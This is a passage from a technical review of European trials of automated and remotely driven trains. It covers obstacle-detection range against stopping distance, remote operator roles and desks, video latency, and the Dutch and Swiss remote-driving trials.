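to stop, where v is its speed in metres per second, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. The first term is the distance that the train covers before it starts to brake. The second is the braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed, so a train going twice as fast needs four times as far to brake.

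Braakman and colleagues use a delay of 1 second and the train's maximum deceleration, 1.1 metres per second squared. The processing steps they could time take a little over 0.4 seconds, and the rest of the second allows for delays in the camera, network and brakes. At 34 km/h (9.44 metres per second), the train travels 9.4 metres before braking and 40.5 metres while braking, a total of about 50 metres. The table repeats the calculation for other speeds and rounds the totals up. The last row applies the formula to the line speed.

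| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 5.6 m | 14.0 m | 20 m |
| 34 km/h | 9.4 m | 40.5 m | 50 m |
| 40 km/h | 11.1 m | 56.1 m | 68 m |
| 80 km/h | 22.2 m | 224.5 m | 247 m |
| 125 km/h | 34.7 m | 548.0 m | 583 m |

Solving the formula for speed gives the top speed at which a train can stop within each detection range. This is 34 km/h for a range of 50 metres, about 41 km/h for 70 metres and about 47 km/h for 90 metres. At these speeds the train stops just as it reaches the obstacle. To stop 15 metres short of it, as the Dutch system is meant to do, the train could go no faster than about 28, 36 and 42 km/h respectively.

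Slippery rails lengthen the stopping distance. If wet leaves cut the deceleration to 0.6 metres per second squared, a train at 34 km/h needs 84 metres to stop instead of 50. The trial included hardly any slippery track.

The system could protect a person in a yard, where the speed limit is 20 km/h, and in good conditions it came close to what is needed in stations, where the limit is 40 km/h. It could not protect anyone on the open line. Braakman and colleagues give the trial's top speed as 125 km/h in some places and 80 km/h in another, but either is far too fast for a detection range of 50 metres. A train that detects a person 50 metres ahead would still be travelling at about 75 km/h when it reached them if it started at 80 km/h, and at about 123 km/h if it started at 125 km/h.

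A human driver often could not stop in time at 125 km/h either, but on a straight line in clear weather a driver can see much further than 50 metres. If the train braked as hard as the Dutch one, a driver who noticed a car 300 metres away and took two seconds to brake would hit it at about 95 km/h. The collision would still be severe, but it would have only about 60% of the energy of one at 123 km/h, and the people in the car would have had several more seconds to get out.

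Braakman and colleagues suggest that NS could consider a limit of 30 km/h on the rest of the route. The eight kilometres would then take at least 16 minutes, compared with 9 to 13 minutes including a stop in the test runs, and a slow train would hold up others on a busy line. They also suggest trackside sensors, which could monitor a level crossing or the far side of a curve and warn the train long before its own cameras could detect an obstacle there. These sensors seem more promising for trains at full speed, because a sensor at the crossing does not need a long range. However, every such place would need sensors, and the train would still not detect an obstacle anywhere else until it was close.

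### What a remote operator can add

At 125 km/h, the train covers 50 metres in 1.4 seconds. If a remote operator watching the train's video starts to react only when the automation raises an alarm, the train will probably hit the obstacle before they can brake.

An operator might do better by recognising something on the zoom camera before the software can measure its distance. But a train at 125 km/h needs 652 metres to stop, including the distance it travels in the three seconds allowed for the video to arrive and the operator to react. The operator would have to be watching that train at the time and spot a person 652 metres away on a screen. This is the same job a GoA2 driver does, but with a poorer view, and it rules out supervising several trains at once.

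A remote operator is much more useful once the train has stopped, because there is time to think. Somebody has to judge whether the object is a person or a plastic sheet, whether the person has left, whether anybody needs an ambulance and whether the train can safely go on. Digitale Schiene Deutschland says its train does not restart by itself because a human can currently assess the situation more quickly and reliably than the technical system. The Dutch train keeps an obstacle in memory for a while after it disappears from view, then lifts the restriction automatically. This is convenient if a worker has stepped off the track, but it could be fatal if the person has fallen under the front of the train, where the cameras cannot see them. The German rule seems clearly better for that reason, even though it makes every stop longer.

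The operator also needs to know whether the train has hit something. Herrmann and colleagues point out that cameras, radar and LiDAR do not show whether a collision has occurred. One earlier system used an acceleration sensor at the front of the train. After a suspected impact, it sent pictures to a control station for a person to assess. However, the system could hardly detect objects passing under the wheels.

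To fill this gap, Herrmann and colleagues tested whether sensors could distinguish running over an object from ordinary jolts, such as those at switches. They fitted a freight wagon with 42 sensors and rolled it over animal bones, roof tiles, wood and pieces of steel at 5 to 15 km/h. A neural network using the acceleration sensors was right 99.6% of the time on average, compared with 85% and 89% for two simpler methods. The tests covered only 60 objects and 96 ordinary events, all at low speed and with one wagon, and the network may do worse on a fast passenger train. Still, an operator who learns that a wheel has run over something knows to have the train inspected before it moves again.

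In the Dutch trial, a remote driver was able to brake the train during automatic running and then drive it onward using video. This helps get a train moving again, provided somebody has established that the track is clear.

### The cost of false alarms

The Dutch train tended to be cautious. It slowed down for people near the platform edge but behind the safety line, and in curves it mistook trains on the neighbouring track for obstacles. Temporary speed restrictions were common in stations.

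Braakman and colleagues rate a false alarm as less serious than a missed obstacle because it disrupts operations without hurting anybody. This is reasonable for an empty train in a yard, but in passenger service a sudden stop can throw standing passengers and delays the trains behind. The zone in which the train slows down extends 1.5 metres from the track and includes part of the platform, so crowds could make a train crawl into every busy station.

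The number of false alarms also determines how much work the remote operators have. If 50 trains each travelled 400 kilometres a day and stopped needlessly once every 1,000 kilometres, the control centre would have to deal with 20 needless stops a day. The Dutch trial, with only 392 kilometres of automatic running, was too short to show whether a system could achieve even that rate. If nearly all alarms are false, operators may also start clearing them without looking carefully and could then miss a real one.

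Engineers can reduce false alarms by narrowing the zones or by waiting until an object has appeared in several pictures. However, a narrower zone gives less warning of somebody about to step onto the track, and waiting for three more pictures takes 0.3 seconds, during which a train at 80 km/h travels almost 7 metres. A digital map can filter out fixed objects without this delay, but not passengers on a platform.

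### Trials in Italy, Czechia and Germany

The Dutch trial is the only recent European trial with detailed results on obstacle detection. In Italy, the state railway group tested a hybrid passenger train at the Bologna San Donato test facility in February and March 2026. According to FS News, the group's own news service, a demonstration in a controlled environment on 17 March covered automatic driving, remote driving and obstacle detection linked to supervised braking. FS News does not report who was on board, the train's speed or how far away it could detect an obstacle, so the demonstration shows that the parts can work together but not how well they do so.

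Gurnik and colleagues describe a more ambitious Czech trial, planned for early 2026 on about 20 kilometres of regional line between Kopidlno and Dolní Bousov, using a converted railcar called EDITA. The line has several unprotected level crossings, and the planned tests include road vehicles on the crossings, animals near the track and poor visibility, all of which the Dutch trial avoided. Two companies supplied the detection systems, and the tests were also meant to show whether equipment from different suppliers is interchangeable. Gurnik and colleagues report no results and do not specify who would be on board.

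Germany's AutomatedTrain project used two trains. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026) reports that the first, a Siemens Mireo, prepared itself for service and ran from a siding to a platform without a driver, at up to 40 km/h. It monitored the track throughout and could brake for obstacles. Digitale Schiene Deutschland does not mention whether test staff were on board. The second train, from the Stuttgart S-Bahn, tested obstacle detection on the public network in shadow mode, in which the equipment monitored the track but did not control the train.

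Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* claims that fully automated driving is feasible on open railways, which is more than these tests showed. The Mireo ran without a driver at the Wegberg-Wildenrath test centre, and the project excluded passengers and level crossings. The train that ran on an open network relied on its driver to brake.

At the German speed limit of 40 km/h, a train with the Dutch delay and braking rate needs 68 metres to stop, just within the 70 metres at which the Dutch LiDAR set could detect a person. Moving empty trains slowly around yards and into stations is therefore a realistic first use for this technology. A train carrying passengers at 125 km/h would need more than eight times that distance to stop, so it would require either sensors that can detect obstacles that far away or a track that people and vehicles cannot reach.

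## What remote operators do

A remote operator may monitor many trains or drive a single one by video, and each job needs different information, controls and skills.

### From watching to driving

Railways, suppliers and researchers in a Europe's Rail project have tried to define these jobs. Their *Documentation of use cases for Remote Driving* (Inzirillo, Le Maguet and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 40 situations that a remote operator might have to handle and sets out three levels of involvement. An observing operator sees basic facts about a train but is not responsible for it. A monitoring operator also receives video, sound and alarms, and can brake the train or sound its horn. A controlling operator is responsible for the train and either drives it by hand or supervises ATO. Controlling operators must regularly confirm that they are alert and may not look after any other train.

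The table divides the work more finely, starting with the least involved.

| Work | What the operator sees | What they decide | What they can command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a fleet | Each train's position, speed and grade of automation, and who is controlling it | Which train needs attention | Nothing until they start monitoring a train |
| Diagnosing a fault | Alarms and data from the train's equipment | What has failed, and whether somebody has to go there | On some trains, individual components |
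| Confirming that the track is clear | Video and sound, and obstacle data if available | Whether the train can safely pass | Brakes and horn |
| Authorising a restart | Video, alarms and the planned journey | Whether the automation may carry on | ATO |
| Holding the brake and horn | Video and sound from a moving train | Whether there is a danger that the automation or driver has missed | Brakes and horn |
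| Driving | All of this, plus the cab displays | Speed, stopping and how to react to hazards | Traction, brakes and most other cab controls |

In the project's design, an operator who wants to restart a train after a fault first takes control of it, and so becomes responsible for what happens next. Restarting a train therefore requires more involvement than its place in the table suggests.

The design also limits which alarms reach an operator. Inzirillo and colleagues give the example of a car stuck on a level crossing. A trackside system warns the train before the crossing is in sight. An operator who is controlling the train gets the warning immediately. If the train is driving itself, the automation can deal with the warning, so the monitoring operators get an alarm only if the train reaches the crossing and has to stop for the car. This spares them many alarms about problems that go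 away, but an operator alerted immediately could use the minutes before the train arrives to find out whether anybody was in the car.

The partners disagreed about the brake and horn. In the proposed design, a monitoring operator who brakes takes control away from whoever is driving. This saves time if the operator sees a person on the track and the driver does not, and avoids distracting the driver with a request for control. Some partners objected that it undermines the driver's responsibility, especially if the operator has no training as a driver. The operator might also stop a train by mistake on a steep climb and hold up the line. A railway could avoid this by giving untrained staff no brake, but they might then have to watch an accident they could have prevented with one.

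An operator watching several trains may, in a hurry, press the emergency brake without first choosing a train. The partners considered it unacceptable to delay braking until the operator had chosen. The system could instead ask which train the operator means and stop them all if no answer comes within a set time. For now, Inzirillo and colleagues recommend immediately stopping every train unless a trial is testing that alternative. This protects the person on the track, but passengers on trains that were in no danger also experience a sudden stop.

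They also argue that a railway cannot rely on one person watching several trains to keep them safe, because when one train needs the operator's full attention, nobody is watching the others. The trains therefore have to be safe without a watcher, and watching can at most reduce delays.

### Waiting for a call

The operator may not need to watch the trains if watching doesn't keep them safe. DLR has developed this idea for years. Naumann, Brandenburger and Jipp (2017) described a remote-control workplace for automated trains, where people would use their skill at judging situations and making decisions to keep trains running during disruptions. DLR called the person in this role a train operator.

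*Tasks, roles, and workplaces in highly automated rail*, by Naumann and Dreßler, describes the current version of the role, in which the operator is on call. Operators do other railway work until an alarm signals that a train needs attention. They then diagnose the problem, advise any staff on board and, if the automation has failed, drive the train remotely. Naumann and Dreßler prefer this to passive monitoring, which would be as monotonous as a GoA2 driver's job.

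The concept depends on the automation detecting when a situation exceeds its limits and calling an operator, a requirement that the DLR psychologist Niels Brandenburger treats as central in a paper for ERA. If the software misses a person on the track, an on-call operator will not be alerted until after the collision, if at all.

Continuous watching would rarely prevent such a collision at full speed either, because the stopping distance is too long. It would also require an alert operator for every moving train, so it would save no staff.

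An operator who has been watching a train can take over sooner than one who has just put down other work, because they already know where the train is and how it has been running. Inzirillo and colleagues suggest a compromise in which operators monitor only certain trains, such as those with a known technical problem or those approaching an important place. This seems sensible because the operator has a reason to pay attention and only needs to do so for a short time.

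The on-call job has less evidence behind it than its supporters sometimes imply. The ERA paper suggests a better workload, less fatigue and quicker reactions than at GoA2, but its diagram of the results omits performance at GoA3 because no comparable measurement was available. Train drivers who tried an early DLR prototype accepted it and thought it would help the railway recover from faults. However, *Remote control concept for automated trains as a fallback system* (Cogan and Milius, 2023) reports that they were no more satisfied while working with it.

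### Watching ATO from Utrecht

*Results of remotely monitored stabling and bringing a train to the station* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by NS and CAF in which ATO drove a train between Hengelo and Enschede at up to 125 km/h while a qualified driver continuously supervised it from NS's head office in Utrecht. This was GoA2 with the supervising driver moved off the train. A safety driver and a test supervisor were on board and could take over or stop the test.

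The desk in Utrecht copied the train's cab, with a traction and brake lever, a horn and a dead man's switch. It showed the cab displays, a map and views from the train's cameras. The engineers had already used it for remote driving, and for this trial they added a button to switch ATO on and off, a numeric keypad and a display showing what ATO was doing.

The keypad was necessary because this line has signals beside the track rather than ETCS. ATO received no trackside information about some of these signals and relied on a camera to read their colours and numbers. If a reading was uncertain, the software prompted the operator to confirm or correct it.

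The operators tried each of five tasks at least three times:

- They could switch ATO on, provided its conditions for starting were met, and could always switch it off.
- They could monitor the train as it drove.
- They could supervise a station stop and start the train again on time, although the trial did not cover the doors.
- They could take over by braking, which disengaged ATO.
- They could correct a misread signal, but usually not at full speed.

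The last task failed because the software could read signals reliably only from 30 to 40 metres away. At 125 km/h, the train covers that distance in about one second. In that time, the reading had to reach Utrecht, and the operator had to compare it with the video, enter the right colour and number, say whether either was flashing, and confirm. The correction then had to travel back to the train.

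Braakman and colleagues suggest better sensors or a lower speed of 80 to 100 km/h. Slowing down would help very little, because even at 80 km/h the train covers 40 metres in 1.8 seconds. If the operator needed five seconds, the train could go no faster than 29 km/h. Cameras that make signals readable from much further away would help more. On a line with ETCS, the operator would largely not need to read signals, because the train receives its limits electronically.

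The monitoring tests were also easier than ordinary service. The train had plenty of clear track ahead, or approached a red signal slowly with 50 metres to spare. The operators were confident in these conditions but hesitant about supervising ATO driving close to the speed limit, especially on slippery rails, because the connection delay would leave them less time to step in. One operator had to step in at a red signal when ATO had not started to brake.

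Only two operators took part in the trial, both already familiar with the desk and with ATO. They noticed little difference between driving remotely and watching ATO drive, partly because they had learned from experience that ATO brakes late but usually stops in time. New operators might brake too soon, or might trust the system without having that experience. One operator reported being more easily distracted when ATO was driving. Only one person said this, but that person was an experienced driver in a short trial with observers in the room, so distraction would probably be worse over a full shift.

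All the tests took place in daylight and good weather, and CAF's engineers sometimes had to reset equipment remotely. The trial showed that a person can remotely supervise and stop one train under ATO. It did not test whether that person could supervise several trains or stay alert for hours.

### Sharing the work

When the driver leaves the cab, several people have to share the driver's duties:

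- The traffic controller's own job stays much the same. In DLR's latest design, the remote operator has to ask the traffic controller before taking over a train, and receives orders as standard text messages.
- A supervisor at the train company receives alarms from trains that nobody is monitoring and assigns an operator to them.
- The remote operator diagnoses the fault and, if necessary, drives.
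- An attendant, if there is one, does what needs a person on the spot. DLR's proposed "train attendant plus" would have extra training and could also drive the train with a tablet.
- Maintenance staff travel to the train if the operator cannot solve the problem. They might also move it at walking pace with a handheld control.

Naumann and Dreßler warn that waiting for technical staff could cause considerable delays at GoA4, which is another reason to start with short trips from a siding to the first station.

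Dividing the work also means that a remote operator could start a train while a technician is climbing aboard, a danger largely avoided with a driver in the cab. Inzirillo and colleagues propose a button beside each cab door that prevents the train from moving while somebody gets on or off. They consider this protection mandatory, though other devices could be used to provide it. They also suggest lights and a buzzer to warn people nearby before the train moves.

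### A sensor fault between stations

Suppose that a GoA4 train loses its obstacle detection halfway between two stations, on a line with level crossings. Inzirillo and colleagues set out two versions of this case, which together give the following sequence:

1. The train detects the fault and brakes to a standstill.
2. It announces to passengers what has happened and asks them to stay on board.
3. It sends an alarm with a request for a driver. This reaches the infrastructure company's operations manager and the train company's supervisor.
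4. The supervisor assigns a remote operator, who checks that the cameras for remote driving work.
5. The operator presses a button to take control.
6. The operator checks the planned journey and then either drives by hand or switches ATO back on and supervises it. ETCS still enforces the speed and movement limits.
7. The operator remains in control until the train can safely run by itself again. If they try to hand it back while the obstacle detection is still out of order, the system does not accept the handover.

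If the cameras do not work at step 4, the operator cannot move the train and the railway has to send a driver. One version of the case therefore requires a driving camera that is independent of the obstacle detection, because otherwise the fault that stopped the train could also leave the operator without a view of the track.

On a closed track, the train can send a request for help without stopping if the probability of hitting an obstacle is below one in ten million per hour and the train can still detect an impact. This exception could spare metro passengers a wait in a tunnel, but a line with level crossings is unlikely to qualify.

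The riskiest decision comes at step 6. With the obstacle detection out of order, the operator is the only lookout, even if ATO controls the speed. The sequence allows for a lower speed but does not set one. Cogan and Milius used 40 km/h in their simulator, based on a German rule for drivers checking a section of track by sight. With the Dutch train's brakes and three seconds for the video delay and the operator's reaction, a train at 40 km/h needs about 90 metres to stop. At that speed, an operator has a reasonable chance of seeing a person in time on a clear day. Reaching a station five kilometres away would take seven and a half minutes, probably much less time than sending a driver.

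### Designing the desk

In *Remote train operation (RTO)*, DLR researchers Dressler, Quante and Mühl (2026) divided the remote operator's workplace into 25 features, each with several options. Ten train drivers and traffic controllers chose the options they found most attractive, first individually and then as a group.

The group chose to make remote operation an on-call job. The system assigns trains to operators and suggests which to deal with first, but the operators decide. They control only one train at a time, take over only when it is standing still, and may do other work while they wait. They drive with a lever, use physical switches for frequent tasks and a touchscreen for the rest, and can see extra data such as axle temperatures and infrared images. They work in control rooms near stations, and passenger trains still have staff on board.

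Around two thirds of the 100 drivers and traffic controllers in a later survey rated their likelihood of training for such a job as moderate or high. That is encouraging for recruitment, although those who answered "moderate" may decide differently once there is a real job with a salary and shifts. The workshop measured what people found attractive, which may differ from what helps them perform well.

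Cogan and Milius tested a much simpler desk at the Technical University of Berlin. In their first experiment, 13 students drove a simulated train for about nine kilometres with a commercial train-simulator console and again with a joystick. The students preferred the console, and asked to hear the train and see its speed on the main screen.

The researchers then improved the desk and tested it with seven train drivers, eleven signallers and dispatchers, and eight students or university staff. Each participant supervised an area on a map for two or three minutes until a sensor failed, then drove the train at up to 40 km/h. The groups' average workload ranged from 26 to 38 on a 100-point scale, and participants felt well aware of the situation. Drivers rated the controls lower than signallers did, perhaps because they could compare them with a real cab.

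These results suggest that people can learn a simple desk quickly. However, the participants knew that a fault was coming and waited only minutes for it, and the study did not examine the data connection. Cogan and Milius left measuring driving performance to a later stage, so the favourable ratings do not show how safely the participants drove.

### Driving with a tablet

The German project ARTE replaced the desk with a tablet running a modified app for model railways. A tablet is cheap, and an attendant can carry it through the train and use it wherever the automation fails. *Human Factors evaluation of a tablet-based train remote control* (Naumann and Adam, 2025) reports three tests with 36 participants in all.

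In the first test, 13 people, mostly train drivers, drove a model train from another room using its camera. They rated the app about 70 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. They needed to know the route and be able to tell when a failed connection had frozen the picture.

The second test used a real regional train on a 1,200-metre test track at Salzgitter. Thirteen people, few of them working train drivers, controlled it from the cab, from the passenger compartment, from beside the track and from a control centre about a kilometre away. In the third test, eight drivers and two attendants drove seven kilometres each way on a public line at up to 40 km/h, first from the cab and then from the passenger compartment. Usability scores in these two tests ranged from 60 to 65.

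The table gives the average workload on a scale where 100 is ideal, higher values mean too much to do and lower values too little.

| Position | Test track | Public line |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's cab | 105 | 84 |
| Passenger compartment | 103 | 83 |
| Beside the train | 104 | Not tested |
| Control centre | 110 | Not tested |

Workload was highest and satisfaction lowest in the control centre, where participants could not see, hear or feel the train and had to cope with long delays and interruptions in the video. The differences in workload are small compared with the variation between participants. But driving from the control centre should have been easier, because everybody did the tasks in the same order and had already practised on the train, and the control centre had an extra monitor for the video.

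Naumann and Adam conclude that tablet control is feasible, especially with staff still on board, but needs better video, smoother controls and more direct feedback. The results support giving a tablet to an attendant, who can walk to the front and look out of the window. They give much weaker support for using a tablet in a control centre, because participants tested this only at low speed on a short test track. On the public line, even drivers sitting in the train's passenger compartment had trouble reading signals on the video.

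### Training and practice

A remote operator needs most of a driver's knowledge as well as some new skills. The course that Cogan and Milius designed covers delayed or poor video, blind spots and the difficulty of judging speed and distance on a screen. They also recommend simulator practice and training in emergencies, communication and problem-solving. Participants rated the course 3.5 out of 5. Most felt they understood the system better, but many were neutral about whether they trusted it or wanted to use it. The researchers suspect that learning about the technical problems made them more cautious. If so, that may be a useful result, because an operator who knows the video can lag is less likely to drive too fast.

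Knowledge of the route is harder to provide. The workshop group at DLR wanted operators to know the routes they drive and to control only the types of train they have trained on. The need for route knowledge limits how large an area one control centre can cover, since nobody can remember the gradients and signals of a whole national network. Inzirillo and colleagues add an automatic check of qualifications before an operator takes control, because they worry that someone at a desk, who sees each train only as a name in a list, could take over the wrong type by mistake.

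Training matters all the more because remote operators handle the tasks that the automation cannot. Brandenburger defends this division of work in the ERA paper, arguing that the first 70 to 80 per cent of a job is often fairly easy and the rest takes far more effort. Automatic speed control belongs to the easy part. The hard part includes loss of train protection, faults that are difficult to diagnose, bad weather and sports fans who force the doors open. Automating a response to every such event would cost too much, so people should keep these decisions.

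The percentages are only an illustration, but the argument about cost is convincing. Even so, people may not make these decisions well. Naumann and Dreßler, who also want people as the fallback, acknowledge that skills suffer when disruptions are rare. As automation improves, operators get less practice, and the problems that still reach them are likely to be the difficult ones.

If a control centre with 15 operators handles five calls a day, and one call in 200 involves a failure of ETCS on the train, the centre deals with such a failure every 40 days on average, but each operator does so only once every 600 days. The procedure that Inzirillo and colleagues describe for this failure is among the most dangerous in their collection. With permission from the infrastructure company, the operator switches off ETCS and drives the train to a safe place without automatic protection. Some reviewers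 doubted that a railway should allow this remotely, and sending a driver seems safer unless the operators rehearse the procedure often.

Brandenburger also argues that whoever is responsible for an action should carry it out. The signal corrections in the Dutch trial illustrate the problem with separating the two. The operator had to catch the software's mistakes within about one second, which would be an unfair task even with practice.

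Operators can keep up their ordinary driving skills by driving regularly. The workshop group at DLR wanted them to drive trains on sections without ATO as well as step in after faults, and the survey included a job moving trains between sidings and stations. This would give operators frequent practice at low speed, but they would still have to rehearse rare faults, such as a failed ETCS unit, in a simulator.

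## Driving a train by video

Remote operators know only what the cameras and instruments send them, and they receive it with a slight delay. Two railways have tested how well people drive under these conditions. In 2024, the Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) had train drivers move a locomotive around a Zurich yard by video at up to 30 km/h. In 2025, NS did the same with a passenger train on a Dutch main line at up to 125 km/h.

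### The loop between train and desk

Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026), in *Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling and bringing a train to the station*, describe the Dutch equipment. Driving with it is a loop:

1. Four cameras at each end of the train film the track through a wide lens and a zoom lens, the coupler, and the pantograph (the arm that draws power from the overhead line).
2. A computer on board compresses the pictures, and a router sends them over the public mobile network.
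3. A computer in Utrecht unpacks the pictures and shows them on the operator's screens.
4. The operator notices something, decides what to do and moves the lever.
5. The command travels back to the train's control computer, which applies power or the brakes.
6. The operator sees the effect in the video and on the speed display, again with a delay.

Glass-to-glass latency is the delay from the camera to the screen. To measure it, the engineers put a display of atomic clock time in front of the train's camera and another beside the desk. They then photographed the desk clock together with the video of the train's clock, and the difference between the two times was the latency. The whole control loop takes longer, because it also includes the operator's reaction, sending the command to the train and the time the brakes need to build up force. Braakman and colleagues give no separate figure for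 sending the command.

### Latency in metres

While the picture is on its way, the train keeps moving. The distance is simply its speed multiplied by the latency.

| Speed | 200 ms | 500 ms | 750 ms | 1.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 0.3 m | 0.7 m | 1.0 m | 1.7 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.7 m | 4.2 m | 6.3 m | 10.0 m |
| 80 km/h | 4.4 m | 11.1 m | 16.7 m | 26.7 m |
| 125 km/h | 6.9 m | 17.4 m | 26.0 m | 41.7 m |

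The Dutch latency was usually 150 to 200 ms but occasionally peaked at up to 1.2 seconds when the mobile network was busy. At 125 km/h, a train travels 6.9 metres during a 200 ms delay, which matters little when it needs nearly 600 metres to stop. During a 1.2-second delay, it travels about 42 metres.

The Swiss latency was longer. SBB aimed for no more than 500 ms. The summary of *Results of remotely controlled shunting* (Rappo, Wyss and Napoli, 2026) gives an average of about 500 ms and a range of 300 to 750 ms, but the main text gives a range of 500 to 750 ms. The paper does not explain how the latency was measured, so the Swiss and Dutch figures may not be strictly comparable. At 30 km/h, a locomotive travels 4.2 metres in 500 ms. That is a lot in a yard, where an operator may have to stop a metre from a buffer stop, but the distance shrinks as the locomotive slows down.

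Operators can get used to a steady delay by braking a little earlier. If the delay keeps changing, the same lever movement takes effect sooner one time and later the next. *Analyses of all data collected during the tests* (Albers, Braakman and de Ruiter, 2026) reports that the Swiss researchers found this variation more of a problem than a longer delay. Rappo and colleagues therefore recommend keeping latency as constant as possible. A control centre could perhaps do this by holding back pictures that arrive early, though this would slightly increase the average delay.

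Railways have hardly any agreed limits for latency. A European standard for cab displays allows 200 ms for new data to appear on the screen after it arrives. For remotely driven cars, Albers and colleagues cite other researchers' proposals that latency stay below 250 ms and vary by less than 150 ms. The Dutch train's latency was usually below 250 ms, but the Swiss locomotive's was not. Unlike a car, a train does not need to be steered, so a railway can probably accept a longer delay at low speed.

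### What the operator can no longer sense

In France, the TELLi project is developing a light train for quiet rural lines and a desk for driving it remotely. Michel, Richard and Berdal watched nine drivers in their cabs for about 13 hours in all to find out what such a desk should provide (*Remote control desk in Industry 4.0 for train driver*, 2024). The drivers said they judged speed mainly by the noise and by how fast the scenery went past, and only sometimes checked the speedometer.

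A remote operator cannot feel the train speed up, slow down or start to roll. In *HTO Analysis on Remote Shunting Operations*, a DLR study of the Zurich trial, Dreßler, Brandenburger and colleagues (2025) report that some participants made up for this by checking the speed display much more often. These participants found it tiring to keep switching between the display and the video, and an operator cannot watch the track while reading the speed. The scenery is also a less reliable guide to speed on a screen. The two Dutch lenses gave different impressions of speed, and in Zurich the locomotive seemed to go faster on a small, sharp picture of the track just ahead than on the large screens.

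Neither trial sent sound from the cab to the desk. NS had expected video to be enough, and its operators heard the train's horn only through a video call with the staff on board. SBB had planned to send sound, but a warning light on the locomotive, meant to alert people near the track, interfered with the microphones. The operators therefore could not hear the brakes release or the locomotive touch another vehicle. Michel and colleagues add that a remote operator cannot smell a fire.

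The operators also found it hard to judge distances, and could see only what the cameras covered. The Dutch cameras missed the area to the right of the train's nose, so the sign where the operator had to stop went out of view before the train reached it. In Zurich, a signal could be beside or behind the front of the locomotive. A driver in the cab would lean out of the window or climb down to look at it, but the operator usually had to call the traffic controller.

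Colour caused the most dangerous problems. The Dutch cameras made red and yellow signals hard to tell apart. In Zurich, a red main signal sometimes looked white on the screen, and the white lights of small shunting signals sometimes looked red or green. Some Dutch signal lamps also pulse with the mains supply, too fast for the eye to notice, but a camera can record the dark moments, so that a steady light appears to go out. This flicker could make one signal look like another, because on Dutch railways a flashing yellow light means that the driver must proceed on sight as another train may be on the track.

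### The Dutch trial

Between June and September 2025, NS completed 92 remote runs, mostly on the stretch between Hengelo and Enschede where it tested ATO. Operators in Utrecht, about 120 kilometres away, drove the train about 750 kilometres in 18 hours and 10 minutes, an average of 41 km/h. A safety driver was on board throughout.

Each test day had a different operator. All were qualified train drivers, but none had driven remotely before. They did three practice runs and then four to seven measured ones. The trial therefore shows how beginners perform, and people who did the job every week would probably do better.

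All of them quickly learned to start, brake and follow signals, and the staff on board felt that they drove safely. Reversing was faster than in ordinary service because a driver has to walk to the other end of the train, while an operator only has to select the other cab. Tasks that depended on judging distance were much harder.

At Enschede Kennispark station, the operators had to stop exactly at a sign. Braakman and colleagues report an average distance from the sign of 0.3 metres, but they counted stops before the sign as positive and stops beyond it as negative, so errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Most stops were close to the sign, but some were more than 20 metres away. With passengers on board, an error that large could leave a door beyond the end of the platform. At buffer stops, operators often thought the train was closer to the buffer than it was.

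The operators tended to brake early and drive cautiously, but several accidentally reached 132 km/h where the limit was 125. They slowed down when they noticed or when a trainer or the safety driver told them, and they blamed the speeding on the missing physical sensations. The extra 7 km/h lengthens the braking distance by about 12%. A warning sound at the desk could have prevented the speeding.

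Watching movement without feeling it can cause nausea. Seven operators filled in a questionnaire about 16 symptoms of motion sickness. Two had none, three had some discomfort that may have had other causes, and two had eight to ten mild symptoms. One of the researchers in the room also felt unwell. The effects were mild and the group was small, but each run lasted only about 12 minutes, with pauses between runs.

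Three operators found it harder than they would like to take in all the information they needed, mainly because of the signals. Four reported more physical effort or finer hand movements. The workload did not fall during the day, so Braakman and colleagues conclude that unfamiliarity was probably not the cause of it. One day is too short to establish that, because growing tiredness may have hidden the benefit of practice.

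### A red signal taken for yellow

The most serious event happened just before a lunch break. The operator had completed several practice and measured runs, and the test leader had just praised how well they were getting used to the system. The traffic controller let the train leave Enschede ten minutes early, so the research leader used the spare time to add a stop at Kennispark. The train reached Kennispark without trouble.

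The second signal after Kennispark was yellow, which is very unusual on this route. The operator braked slightly, as the train protection required, but later said they had not consciously registered the signal. The next signal was red, but the operator, after hesitating between yellow and red, decided that it was yellow and announced this to the staff on the train. By the time the operator realised the mistake, the safety driver had already stepped in and braked harder. The train stopped a safe distance before the signal.

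The operator was visibly upset. They said the praise had made them overconfident, and that they had been trying to drive less cautiously, closer to their normal style. Braakman and colleagues attribute the mistake to a combination of the colours on the screen, tiredness, expectations from earlier runs and unfamiliarity with the system.

A driver who has noticed a yellow signal expects the next one to be red. This operator had missed the yellow signal, so could judge the next one only by its colour on the screen. Better colour might well have prevented the mistake, even though the other causes would have remained.

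The desk also lacked a warning that the cab had. On NS trains, a system called ORBIT alerts the driver when the train may be going too fast to stop before a red signal. It sounded twice during the trial, with a different operator driving each time, and once was during this event. Only the staff on board could hear it. NS could send the alert to the desk as well, which seems an obvious improvement. Braakman and colleagues do not say whether automatic train protection would have stopped the train if nobody had been in the cab.

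The paper's summary and conclusion report one safety-related intervention in the whole trial and present this as a sign of a robust and safe system, but the main text describes two. Besides the intervention at the red signal, the safety driver had to step in when an operator did not recognise a flashing yellow one. Two interventions in 92 runs is one in every 46. At that rate, an operator who made ten such trips a day would need help about every five days. The true rate is very uncertain, since two events are compatible with anything from one in 13 runs to one in 380. But even one in 380 would be hard to accept on a train with nobody on board to step in.

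The operators also did only part of the driver's job. A dead man's device stops the train if the driver does not respond regularly. Drivers normally operate it with a foot pedal, but the desk had a button, and operators missed it so often that the train kept making emergency stops. After the first day, the safety driver took over the device. This was sensible, but it meant the trial barely tested a basic protection against an operator who faints or falls asleep. The safety driver also tested the brakes before the runs and told the operator about some warning lights and sounds that did not reach the desk.

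### Shunting in Zurich

SBB held its trial in February and March 2024. Twenty-four of its drivers, aged 20 to 59 with one to 33 years of experience, controlled a locomotive in the Mülligen yard from an office a few kilometres away. The train builder Alstom supplied the equipment. Three large screens showed a panorama from the cab, and a smaller one showed the space just in front of the locomotive, which participants found very helpful for close manoeuvres. As in the Dutch trial, a driver in the cab could take over at any time.

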